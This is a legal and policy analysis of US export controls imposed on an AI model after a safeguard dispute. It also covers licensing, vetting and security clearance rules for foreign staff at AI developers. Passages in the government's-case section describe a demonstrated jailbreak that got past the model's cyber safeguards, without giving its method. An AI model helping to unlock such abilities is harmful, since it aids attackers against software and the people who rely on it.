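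Commerce could instead rely on Rozenshtein's suggestion that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. This would avoid the argument about release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models and did not identify any controlled answers. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify a ban on all use only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the strength of the safeguards, which the two sides disputed.

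Congress has been assuming that current law does not cover remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by August 2026, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about export rules. The bill mainly targets Chinese use of American chips in data centers outside China. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS has "no authority to require a license" in such cases.

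The pending bill's sponsors, BIS's own opinions and long industry practice all support the same reading of existing law. The bill alone would not prove that reading, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. The November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power is also consistent with it, because BIS attached that control to the shipment of chips, which is plainly an export, and did not simply require a license to log in.

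The bill would matter to foreign staff as well as customers if it passes. Its definition covers a foreign person who accesses an item from a different physical location, if Commerce finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. An Indian engineer in San Francisco who works with a model on servers in Virginia would fit the definition, even though both are in the United States. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and users need a license.

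Anthropic had a possible defense in the exclusion for published software. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defense plausible because so many people could use Fable 5. But Anthropic's customers receive only answers, never the software, which undermines both this defense and Commerce's claim of an export.

The Treasury Department can use sanctions to restrict some services that the EAR do not cover, such as certain cloud services it already restricts for Russia. But its sanctions power comes from a different statute, which exempts "informational materials", and Lutnick did not rely on that statute.

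The letter probably exceeded Commerce's authority in covering ordinary remote use, whether by a customer in Canada or a foreign employee in California. Commerce has a stronger case for employees who handle the weights directly. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and opening a file of weights is much closer to the kind of access that BIS has always treated as a release. A letter that covered only those employees might well survive in court.

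### The government's case

The government's account is that it imposed the export control as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the flaw could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

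Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If these results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to limit attackers.

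Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government also had a better argument than the one about those particular flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. One successful jailbreak suggests that someone may find another that unlocks more of the model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in its June 12 statement that people will probably find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of abilities eventually. An official who waited for proof of serious harm might therefore act too late.

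This is a good argument for restricting Fable 5, but a weak one for restricting it by nationality. An American criminal with a jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one, and export law can't stop him from using the model. Anthropic's decision to shut out everyone addressed the concern better than the letter did.

Kessler defended the decision in his July testimony. A member of Congress asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House before Lutnick acted. Kessler would not confirm or deny it but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When she asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Anthropic, however, reported that the center's researchers had tested both the original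 safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible if the researchers reached that view after June 12, or if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

Other officials have described export controls as a way to make companies cooperate. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that in October Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the controls an appropriate way to keep labs in line. He cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of a technology as precedents. Michael said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back the model.

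Michael's position makes practical sense, because the June 2 order relies on companies to volunteer, and a company that expects no consequences may not. But section 744.22(b) is meant to keep items away from foreign military intelligence services, not to make companies cooperate. A developer that fought a future letter in court could quote Michael as evidence that the stated ground was a pretext. Foreign employees have a further reason to object to this use of the rules, since they would lose access to their work because of a dispute over their employer's conduct.

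### How the lawsuit ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States in federal court in Washington on June 23, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), was that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid the government from enforcing it.

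Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether remote use is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next challenger may have the same trouble, because an 18-day restriction can do a lot of damage to a business but usually ends before a court can rule on it.

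### How quickly access can end

Lutnick's letter arrived three days after Anthropic released the models, and foreign persons everywhere lost access within hours. Lutnick did not have to publish a rule, consult other departments or show Anthropic his evidence. Restoring access took much longer, even for a company that could hold daily talks with senior officials. Anthropic's foreign employees waited 14 days for permission to use Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

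The restriction also applied to foreign governments. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Under the letter, the institute would have needed a license to repeat those tests after June 12, just when other governments had the most reason to want an independent account of the flaw. A foreign observer stationed at Anthropic that evening would have lost access to both models, along with customers and foreign staff.

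## How does a company get permission for a foreign employee to do controlled work?

Anthropic's foreign employees regained access because their employer could negotiate with the Commerce Secretary. Ordinarily, a company applies to BIS for a license that names one employee, and keeps that employee off the controlled work until BIS grants it. BIS approves most of these applications, so the wait is usually a bigger problem than the risk of refusal. The average export license took about two months in 2025, and preparation can take even longer.

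Suppose a California AI developer designs its own chips and wants its Indian engineer, who has an H-1B visa, to join the design team. Some of the team's confidential files fall under ECCN 3E001, which covers technology for making certain listed electronics.

### Before the application

The company has to classify its files before it can know whether the engineer needs a license. It can do this itself or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification. BIS closed 3,700 classification requests in fiscal 2023 and took 201 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. License applications took 38 days that year. A company that wants the engineer at work soon will probably classify the files itself and accept the risk of a mistake. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine at roughly $374,000 or more per violation under the EAR and over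 $1.2 million under the ITAR. If the files might be military, the State Department decides which of the two sets of rules applies.

The company also checks her citizenship and immigration status. She is an Indian citizen without a green card, so India counts as the export destination. The company should have worked this out before she arrived, because its visa petition included a certification about export licenses. Upadhyay advises employers to have immigration and export lawyers review such petitions together.

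A foreign employee may qualify for a license exception. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but Just Security reports that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under one of the better-known exceptions, the Strategic Trade Authorization, exporters shipped $166.4 million of goods to the United Kingdom in 2022, according to BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with the United Kingdom, 2022*. BIS lists it among the exceptions for India too. Each exception has its own conditions and excludes some technology, so companies still apply for licenses for British and Indian staff.

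The advanced chip controls have a separate exemption for people inside the United States. Since October 7, 2022, companies have not needed a license to release certain technology and source code for advanced computing and chip manufacturing to Chinese nationals in the country, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that the exemption could create a significant risk of unauthorized technology transfers. It covers only section 742.6(a)(6) of the EAR, so releasing a chip design that also falls under another control may still require a license. BIS's November 2026 changes to the chip controls may have altered the exemption.

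### What BIS asks about the engineer

If no exception applies, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license. The bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application, and BIS returns any that lists more. A team with eight foreign engineers needs eight applications, even if they will all read the same files. BIS has occasionally authorized a group of releases by rule, as it did for some quantum technology in 2024.

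The company must upload copies of the engineer's current passport, visa and work authorization. In practice, it therefore has to hire her and get her into the country before it can apply, without knowing whether she will be allowed to do the intended job. Many employers will need other work for her in the meantime.

The company's letter of explanation describes the technology, the address where the employee will see it, the form in which she will receive it and the limits of what she will learn. BIS wants a detailed account of her duties and won't accept "for research purposes" as a description. It also asks whether comparable technology is available abroad. The application form has a box for the dollar value of the export, where the company may enter $1.

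The résumé includes much more than an employer would normally request. It lists every citizenship and permanent residency she holds, her place of birth, her schools, her publications and any military service, including compulsory service. For each past job, it gives the employer's address and the technical skills she acquired. The company must explain any gaps. BIS uses this information to judge whether she might pass the technology to someone else. Her birthplace doesn't affect whether she needs a license, but the officials who decide on the license will see it. They will also see any family or property she has in the United States, which may count in her favor.

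Under the guidelines, the company should also explain what benefit it expects from the person, such as a better product or a new technical process. A developer would struggle to identify such a benefit for a foreign observer, who reports on the work without contributing to it.

### Review and deadlines

BIS can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Few cases reach either committee. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications of all kinds, while the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases and the Advisory Committee reviewed 45. The clock on an application stops only in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question, according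 to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

By law, the government must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) averaged 62 days per application in 2025, across about 30,500 applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS called this expeditious and noted that a government shutdown had lasted 43 days that year. The average was still 24 days longer than in fiscal 2023, when BIS had more applications to process.

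Exporters report much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 of them, many in the semiconductor business, and 56% said their reviews averaged more than 180 days. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A July 2026 letter to BIS, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), linked the delays to the loss of about 20% of Commerce's staff. It cited reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit.

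Both accounts can be true. BIS averages only the applications it has finished, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't affect the average until BIS decides it. The surveys are small, and companies with a grievance are more likely to answer them.

Most of this evidence concerns shipments of goods, but the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that do business with China, also asked its members about foreign staff. Seven of the 20 companies that answered said delays in deemed-export licenses had hurt their recruiting and research staffing. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

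BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the license conditions. A typical license requires a yearly report on whether the engineer's job or immigration status has changed. She must certify in writing that she understands the conditions and will get any required authorization before passing the technology on. GAO told BIS in June 2025 to consult the other departments before changing license conditions.

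BIS licenses generally last four years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). But the engineer's license is valid only while her visa and work authorization are, so if her visa lapses, she loses access to the files as well as her right to work. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the license. BIS may also waive the yearly report for a plant tour or a visit of less than a year, so the procedure covers short-term visitors as well as permanent staff.

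### A British, an Indian and a Chinese engineer

Companies rarely apply for deemed-export licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed 1,457 deemed-export applications worldwide in 2022, compared with 39,045 for ordinary exports, according to its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022*. The deemed-export count includes releases to foreign nationals working in third countries.

In the same year, BIS denied one of the 112 applications it reviewed for Indian nationals and none of the 25 for British nationals. The difference in the number of applications probably has more to do with how many Indian engineers work in the United States on temporary visas than with any special suspicion of them. In 2022, BIS's country chart listed 16 categories of control, five of which applied to India and four to the United Kingdom.

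BIS denied 3 of 482 licenses for Chinese nationals in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). BIS received 1,207 deemed-export applications that year, so about 40% were for Chinese nationals if the two counts cover the same cases.

| | British engineer | Indian engineer | Chinese engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export applications | 25 in 2022 | 112 in 2022 | 482 in 2020 |
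| Outcome | 24 approved, 1 returned | 102 approved, 1 denied, 9 returned | 3 denied |
| Average wait in 2022 for all applications involving the country, including goods | 22 days | 37 days | About 77 days |
| EAR exceptions for partner countries | Yes, for some technology | Yes, for some technology | None comparable |
| ITAR licenses | No general policy of denial | No general policy of denial | Policy of denial |

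The 77-day figure comes from Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time. He told Congress that the average for all countries was about 40 days, the South China Morning Post reported. All three waits predate the slowdown of 2024 and 2025.

A "returned" application is one that BIS sent back without a decision, usually because the company had not fixed a serious defect. From 2018 to 2022, BIS returned 70 of the 509 applications for Indian nationals and denied just one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that approval rates depend heavily on whether returned applications are counted. At first, it matters little to the engineer whether the application is returned or denied, because she can't start the work either way.

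The low refusal rates are also weaker evidence of an open system than they seem, because, as CSET cautions, companies mostly apply when they expect approval. A manager who doubts that BIS will approve a Chinese engineer can give the job to someone else, and the statistics don't record that decision. The figures do show that BIS does not routinely refuse people just because they are Chinese nationals. Companies that found a suitable person and were willing to wait usually got their license.

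### Why Chinese nationals face a harder rule for military data

The State Department is much stricter. Under section 126.1 of the ITAR, its policy is to deny licenses for certain countries, including China. A company therefore normally cannot get a license for a Chinese engineer to work with military technical data, even if the engineer has a good résumé and the company has careful safeguards. The ITAR also count former citizenships, so the same policy could apply to a Canadian who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago.

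Few people at an AI developer work on weapons, but the policy can still affect those who test models. A company could apply to BIS for a license for a Chinese biologist to test a model on weapons questions, wait three months, and then find that the model's answers fall under the ITAR instead.

The ITAR also contain a rule, section 126.18, based on more than nationality. It lets foreign companies and other organizations that already have permission to hold American defense articles share them with employees of other nationalities. Those employees must have a security clearance from the host government, or the organization must have screened them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The screening covers regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

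In Just Security, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel use Section 126.18 as a model for how American developers could vet their own staff, although the section does not let a California developer show military data to a Chinese employee. The model has an advantage over a nationality test because a British engineer with a consulting business in Shanghai would pass that test but fail a review of her contacts.

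An ordinary Chinese engineer may not pass a review of her contacts either. If she phones her parents every week and visits them at New Year, she has continuing contact with Chinese nationals and travels to China regularly. An employer that treated those facts as disqualifying would exclude nearly everyone who grew up in China, much as a nationality test would. The review works only if someone looks at who the contacts are and separates those who are a reason for concern, such as a cousin who works for a military laboratory, from those who are not, such as a retired schoolteacher.

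### Technology control plans

BIS expects the company to submit a technology control plan with its application. The plan is a written procedure for controlling who can access the technology, so that it is not released to anyone the license does not cover. For example, a license for an Indian engineer does not cover a Brazilian colleague.

BIS looks for six elements in a plan:

- a commitment to compliance from management
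- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation

For the chip team, this could mean a locked room, a separate folder for the 3E001 files and a list of the people who may open that folder. The company would also train those people and check from time to time that the list matches who actually has access. Defense contractors, chip manufacturers and universities have used such plans for decades.

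Khawam and Schnabel argue that AI developers need to change the part on information security. An ordinary company can log who opened which file, because its controlled information already exists in files. An internal model can produce controlled information on request, so a log of file access would miss the release. Khawam and Schnabel propose that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would discourage misuse, help the company find violations and provide the records it needs if it decides to report one to the government.

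This seems right, with two limitations. A log records a release only after it happens, so it can't prevent one. The logs may also contain the controlled answers, so a foreign security analyst who checks them for violations could receive an unlicensed export herself. A developer would have to restrict who reviews the logs of its weapons tests as carefully as who runs the tests.

Their other main proposal is to match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only the status and list checks. The company would also review the substantive contacts of people who query unreleased models or who run cyberattack and weapons tests. The strictest vetting would be for the few who could copy the raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards. For them, the company could borrow from SEAD-4, the government's guidelines for deciding on security clearances, which consider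 foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. It would add a detailed questionnaire and keep checking after hiring.

The SL5 Task Force proposes a similar arrangement in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.

Graded vetting is clearly better than treating every foreign employee as a suspect, but the middle group, "people who query unreleased models", may be larger than the proposal implies. At a company whose engineers use such models every day, it could include most of the technical staff, and the company would have to review the foreign contacts of hundreds or thousands of people. It could instead review only staff who use models without the usual safeguards, since those models are the most likely to output controlled information.

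Vetting also does not replace a license. If the engineer's work requires one, even a spotless background check leaves the company waiting for BIS.

### When screening becomes discrimination

A developer that reserves sensitive jobs for US citizens to avoid the licensing process can break the law. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, most employers may not refuse to hire citizens, recent green card holders, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status. The statute makes an exception where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires the employer to discriminate. The deemed-export rule does not require it, because green card holders and "protected individuals", a term BIS defines by reference to section 1324b, are not foreign persons under the EAR.

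The Justice Department has pursued employers who misread the export rules. Honda Aircraft paid about $44,600 in 2019 over job advertisements that excluded eligible non-citizens. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a claim that it had demanded foreign passports from green card holders. The company had combined its export check with its check that new employees may work in the United States.

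The Justice Department's best-known case was against SpaceX, filed in August 2023. The department alleged that from 2018 to 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had refused to hire them, while wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. SpaceX argued in a Texas federal court that the administrative judge hearing the case held office unconstitutionally, and the court halted the proceedings. In February 2025, under the new administration, the department moved to drop the case. No judge ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated, and the anti-discrimination statute has not changed.

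The Indian engineer has less protection because people on H-1B visas are not protected individuals under section 1324b. That section does not stop a company from rejecting her to avoid needing a license. But civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, and a company that turned away Chinese applicants while hiring British ones on the same visa would risk a claim. It is safer to ask everyone the same questions about status and to consider nationality only for work that involves controlled technology.

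### Confidential checks and the government's offer of help

State law restricts how a company can investigate the people it hires. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer uses an outside firm's report on someone's background. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy.

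This is reasonable for an ordinary job, but it can defeat a check for espionage. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." A foreign agent who read the report would learn what the investigators knew and what they had missed.

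Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. They also suggest that the government do the confidential part itself and give the company only a recommendation. Under either change, an honest employee could lose access to her work without ever learning why if investigators confused her with a namesake or misidentified her brother's employer. A right to have a second official review the evidence would reduce that risk without showing her the file.

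The government has already offered some help with vetting staff. A week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with "personnel vetting". Participation is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), and the memorandum gives no company a right to the help.

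The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to set up the partnerships. The memorandum does not require them to publish the agreements or name the companies, so vetting help could have begun without a public announcement. It also sets no standard for the vetting and has no provision on whether a favorable result would count toward an export license. Having it count would be especially useful to a developer waiting for a BIS license for a Chinese engineer.

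## What do security clearances and cleared-site rules forbid?

Export rules let a developer show foreign staff most of its work and apply for a license to show them the rest. By contrast, nobody may see classified information without prior government approval, which normally goes only to US citizens. A green card doesn't change this, although it exempts its holder from the EAR's deemed export rules.

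The rules for classified information cover potential access, which the EAR does not treat as a release. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for companies that handle government secrets, defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A company therefore can't leave a classified file within reach of an uncleared employee, even if it trusts her not to read it.

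### How a person gets a clearance

Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage a leak could do. *Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires anyone who sees it to have a personnel clearance (a favorable decision after a background investigation), a need to know the particular information, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Only US citizens qualify for access, apart from a narrow exception for some foreign specialists.

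At a private company, the employer starts the clearance process. It must first decide that the employee needs access for a classified contract, and it may not get extra staff cleared in case a contract arrives later. The employee proves her citizenship, gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86. Investigators check records and may interview her. Adjudicators then apply the SEAD-4 guidelines, which Khawam and Schnabel would also use to vet AI staff, and resolve any doubt against the applicant.

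Even with the right clearance, a person may see a classified document only if they need it for government work. Whoever holds the document must check this before sharing it, so an engineer cleared for one Secret project can't browse the files of another.

A rejected applicant gets written reasons, as far as security allows, and can reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people. The head of the agency can withhold any of these steps if it would reveal classified information. Even so, a case of mistaken identity would be easier to correct under this process than under the confidential checks that Khawam and Schnabel suggest.

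A company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, so it could not put forward an observer who works for somebody else, even an American. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a guide from the Pentagon agency that runs most background investigations, states that Americans employed directly by NATO represent NATO's interests and may see only US secrets that officials have already authorized for release to NATO. An American on the staff of an international inspectorate could read export-controlled code freely but would probably face the same limit on classified files.

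### How long a clearance takes

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, from April to June, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. The wait for a Secret clearance was more than three times BIS's 62-day average for export licenses in 2025. Adjudication took longer than investigation for both Top Secret clearances (126 days versus 97) and Secret clearances (117 days versus 59).

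Other official figures are lower because they exclude adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for investigations in the tier that includes Top Secret and 40 days in the tier that includes Secret. An applicant who has lived abroad or has relatives there may well be in the slowest tenth, because investigators have more to check.

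It is hard to tell whether waits are growing. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the fiscal year, but those figures also leave out the slowest tenth. The backlog of investigations did grow from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. GAO has warned that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight.

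The council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of the workers whom agencies vet start work after only a preliminary decision. The responsible agency can also give citizens, but not non-citizens, temporary access to classified information during the investigation.

### Limited access for non-citizens

The exception for foreign specialists, a Limited Access Authorization, lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for one program or project and ends when that work does. It is not a clearance, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) treats any access beyond its scope as a compromise of classified information.

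Suppose the California developer wins a Secret contract to adapt a model for planning military supply flights, and wants its Indian engineer on the team. Under the manual, she must have unusual skills that the contract urgently needs, and there must be no suitable American readily available. The second condition is harder to meet because it covers Americans who could obtain a clearance as well as those who have one, so the developer can't just argue that its cleared staff are busy. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must also approve.

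The executive order also bars the engineer from seeing anything classified above the level that the United States could release to India, and it requires that investigators be able to examine the past ten years of her life. If she spent eight of those years in Bangalore, they would need records from India. The head of an agency or its senior security official can make exceptions to the order's requirements to further substantial national security interests.

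Only current citizenship matters under the order, unlike under the ITAR. The authorization is nearly useless for a current Chinese citizen, because it can't cover anything officials would refuse to release to China.

DCSA also requires the company to obtain either a written decision that the information is releasable or an export license from the State Department before applying. The company then submits a technology control plan, and investigators examine the engineer as thoroughly as they would an applicant for Top Secret. She can receive access to information classified no higher than Secret.

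The authorization can't cover:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data, the nuclear category discussed below, or its close relative, Formerly Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- information about securing government communications
- secrets that another government supplied, although DCSA allows access if that government consents in writing
- NATO information, unless the person's own NATO government vouches for her and she works on a specific NATO contract

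These exclusions bar foreign staff from much of the classified AI work a developer would need done. A foreign researcher could perhaps help with the supply flights, but she could not examine how a model handles intelligence reports, even if she were very good at finding the model's mistakes.

A foreign observer fits the exception even less well, because the observer would be there to inform another government and would have no skill that a US contract urgently needed. The manual leaves agencies free to grant access to other people under separate authority, and the U.S. Code lets the President permit exceptions to the usual background-investigation rule for government employees. Neither provision lets a company admit an observer.

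### The facility clearance

A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before any of its employees may see classified information. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* bars companies from applying for themselves. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor them, and may do so only for work that requires access to classified information.

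The company must operate in the United States under US law. Its top manager, its facility security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program all need clearances. A developer with a non-citizen chief executive would therefore have a problem, even if every engineer on the contract were American. Permission to store classified material requires a separate decision.

DCSA aims to vet 90% of facility clearances within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. The 14 days do not include the time it takes to find a sponsor or clear the managers.

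A company with a facility clearance can still employ foreign staff on unclassified projects, as long as they can't see or overhear classified work. In practice, a developer would give the cleared team separate rooms and computers.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Before granting a facility clearance, the government checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The government-wide test in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* treats a company as under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to "direct or decide" matters affecting its management or operations, in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. The power may come from shares, a contract or influence over board appointments, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

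A company discloses its foreign ties on Form SF 328. Officials weigh these ties along with the foreign government's record of espionage, the sensitivity of the information and any security agreement between the two countries. A new applicant under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can't get a clearance until it has dealt with the problem. A company that already has one may usually keep it while negotiating in good faith, provided no classified information seems to be at risk.

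| Foreign interest's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies that it will not get classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but not control | Security control agreement | A cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to the most sensitive categories usually requires a further national-interest finding |
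| Controls the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares independently |
| Has influence through a contract, loan or income | Change or end the arrangement, add a security committee, or separate the classified unit | The foreign interest loses its route to the secrets or the contract |

Reviews of foreign influence may extend to a developer's unclassified contracts. *New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a May 2024 instruction that told Pentagon agencies to start checking foreign influence over companies with such contracts. Final rules were not yet out when Wiley wrote the note. The change would matter to AI developers because they can sell the Pentagon a lot of unclassified software.

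### Would a resident observer count as foreign influence?

An observer who only watches, asks questions and reports home would probably not put a developer under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Despite the word "influence" in its name, the FOCI test requires a power to direct or decide. The observer could still learn secrets by accident, but the rules on visitors address that risk.

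The answer changes if the observer can stop the company's work. If an agreement lets a British official pause any large training run until the company has answered her questions, she has the power to decide an operational matter, and that power counts even if she never uses it. The remaining question is whether a pause could harm a classified contract. It plainly could if the Pentagon is waiting for that model. The company has a better argument if the run is for a consumer product, but that argument is weakened because developers often build government and commercial products on the same underlying model.

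An observer's right to see any document on demand would also raise this problem. If the right covers classified files, the observer can make a decision that leads to unauthorized access. A clause excluding those files would remove most of the problem.

Informal pressure is harder to judge. An observer who can't stop a training run could still threaten that her government will close its market to the company if the run continues. The text covers power that a foreign interest exercises "directly or indirectly", but it is doubtful that threatening a company, or giving it a strong reason to listen, amounts to having the power to decide. The responsible agency has a lot of discretion and might treat a Chinese observer differently from a British one even if their terms were identical.

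Most of the usual remedies insulate the company from the foreign party, which would defeat the purpose of having an observer, but two could still work. The company could put its classified work in a separate unit that the observer never enters. The agreement could also let the observer request a pause but leave the decision to a US official, so that no foreign interest had the power to decide. The drawback of the second remedy is that the observer's government would have to rely on an American to act on her concerns.

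### Foreign visitors and assignees

A cleared company may not disclose classified information to a foreign person unless its contract provides for this and the agency responsible for the information has agreed in writing. For a visit that involves classified information, the visitor's government must send a request, normally through its embassy.

US officials can approve a visit request, deny it, or decline to decide. If they approve it, they specify what the visitor may see, and the company may still refuse to receive her. If they deny it, the company may receive her but may tell her only what is already public. They may decline to decide because the visit does not support a US government program. The visit can then go ahead only if the company has an export authorization for the information and the visitor's government has vouched for her.

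The manual is stricter about long stays, allowing an extended classified assignment only when it is essential under a contract or an agreement between governments. One of its examples is a liaison officer for a multinational program. A treaty that placed observers at AI developers might meet this test, but a developer's own invitation would not, unless a contract made the observer's presence essential.

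Once the visitor arrives, the company must control her access and keep a record of the visit for a year. She can't take custody of classified material, except as an official courier for her government. If she stays for an extended period, the company normally needs a technology control plan covering all export-controlled information, including unclassified material. The same applies to foreign nationals who work permanently at a cleared site.

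The company may not tell a foreign visitor how much access the government has authorized or what limits it has imposed, which would be especially awkward for an observer. She may not learn whether a closed door hides a secret or just an office that nobody thought to show her. She could report what she saw, but not how much of the company's work she had missed. That greatly reduces the value of a report meant to reassure a rival state.

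The manual gives US officials two rights that it does not give foreign officials. US government inspectors may enter a contractor's site on official business by showing their credentials, and American officials who oversee a purchasing program there keep control of their notes.

### What officials may disclose to a foreign government

The National Disclosure Policy governs which classified military information the United States may release to other governments. In outline, it sets the highest level of information that officials may release to each country in each category. Officials receive the document on a need-to-know basis, so a company or foreign government can't look up these limits. An agency needs an exception to exceed them. An interagency committee considers requests case by case, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can also grant exceptions.

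Many countries also have security agreements with the United States, in which each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as the other would. Such an agreement makes disclosure possible but does not require it or authorize any particular release. There is no complete public list of these agreements because some governments have asked to keep theirs confidential.

The agreements also restrict what a recipient may pass on. A British observer could share what she learned with authorized officials in London, but the British government would need American consent before telling the Chinese government. This restriction works well within an alliance but is a poor fit for an international inspectorate, whose purpose is to inform several states at once, including some that the United States would never trust with the underlying secrets.

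### Why Restricted Data is harder to share

Most classified information is secret under an executive order, which a president can change, but Restricted Data is secret under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and related information about nuclear material.

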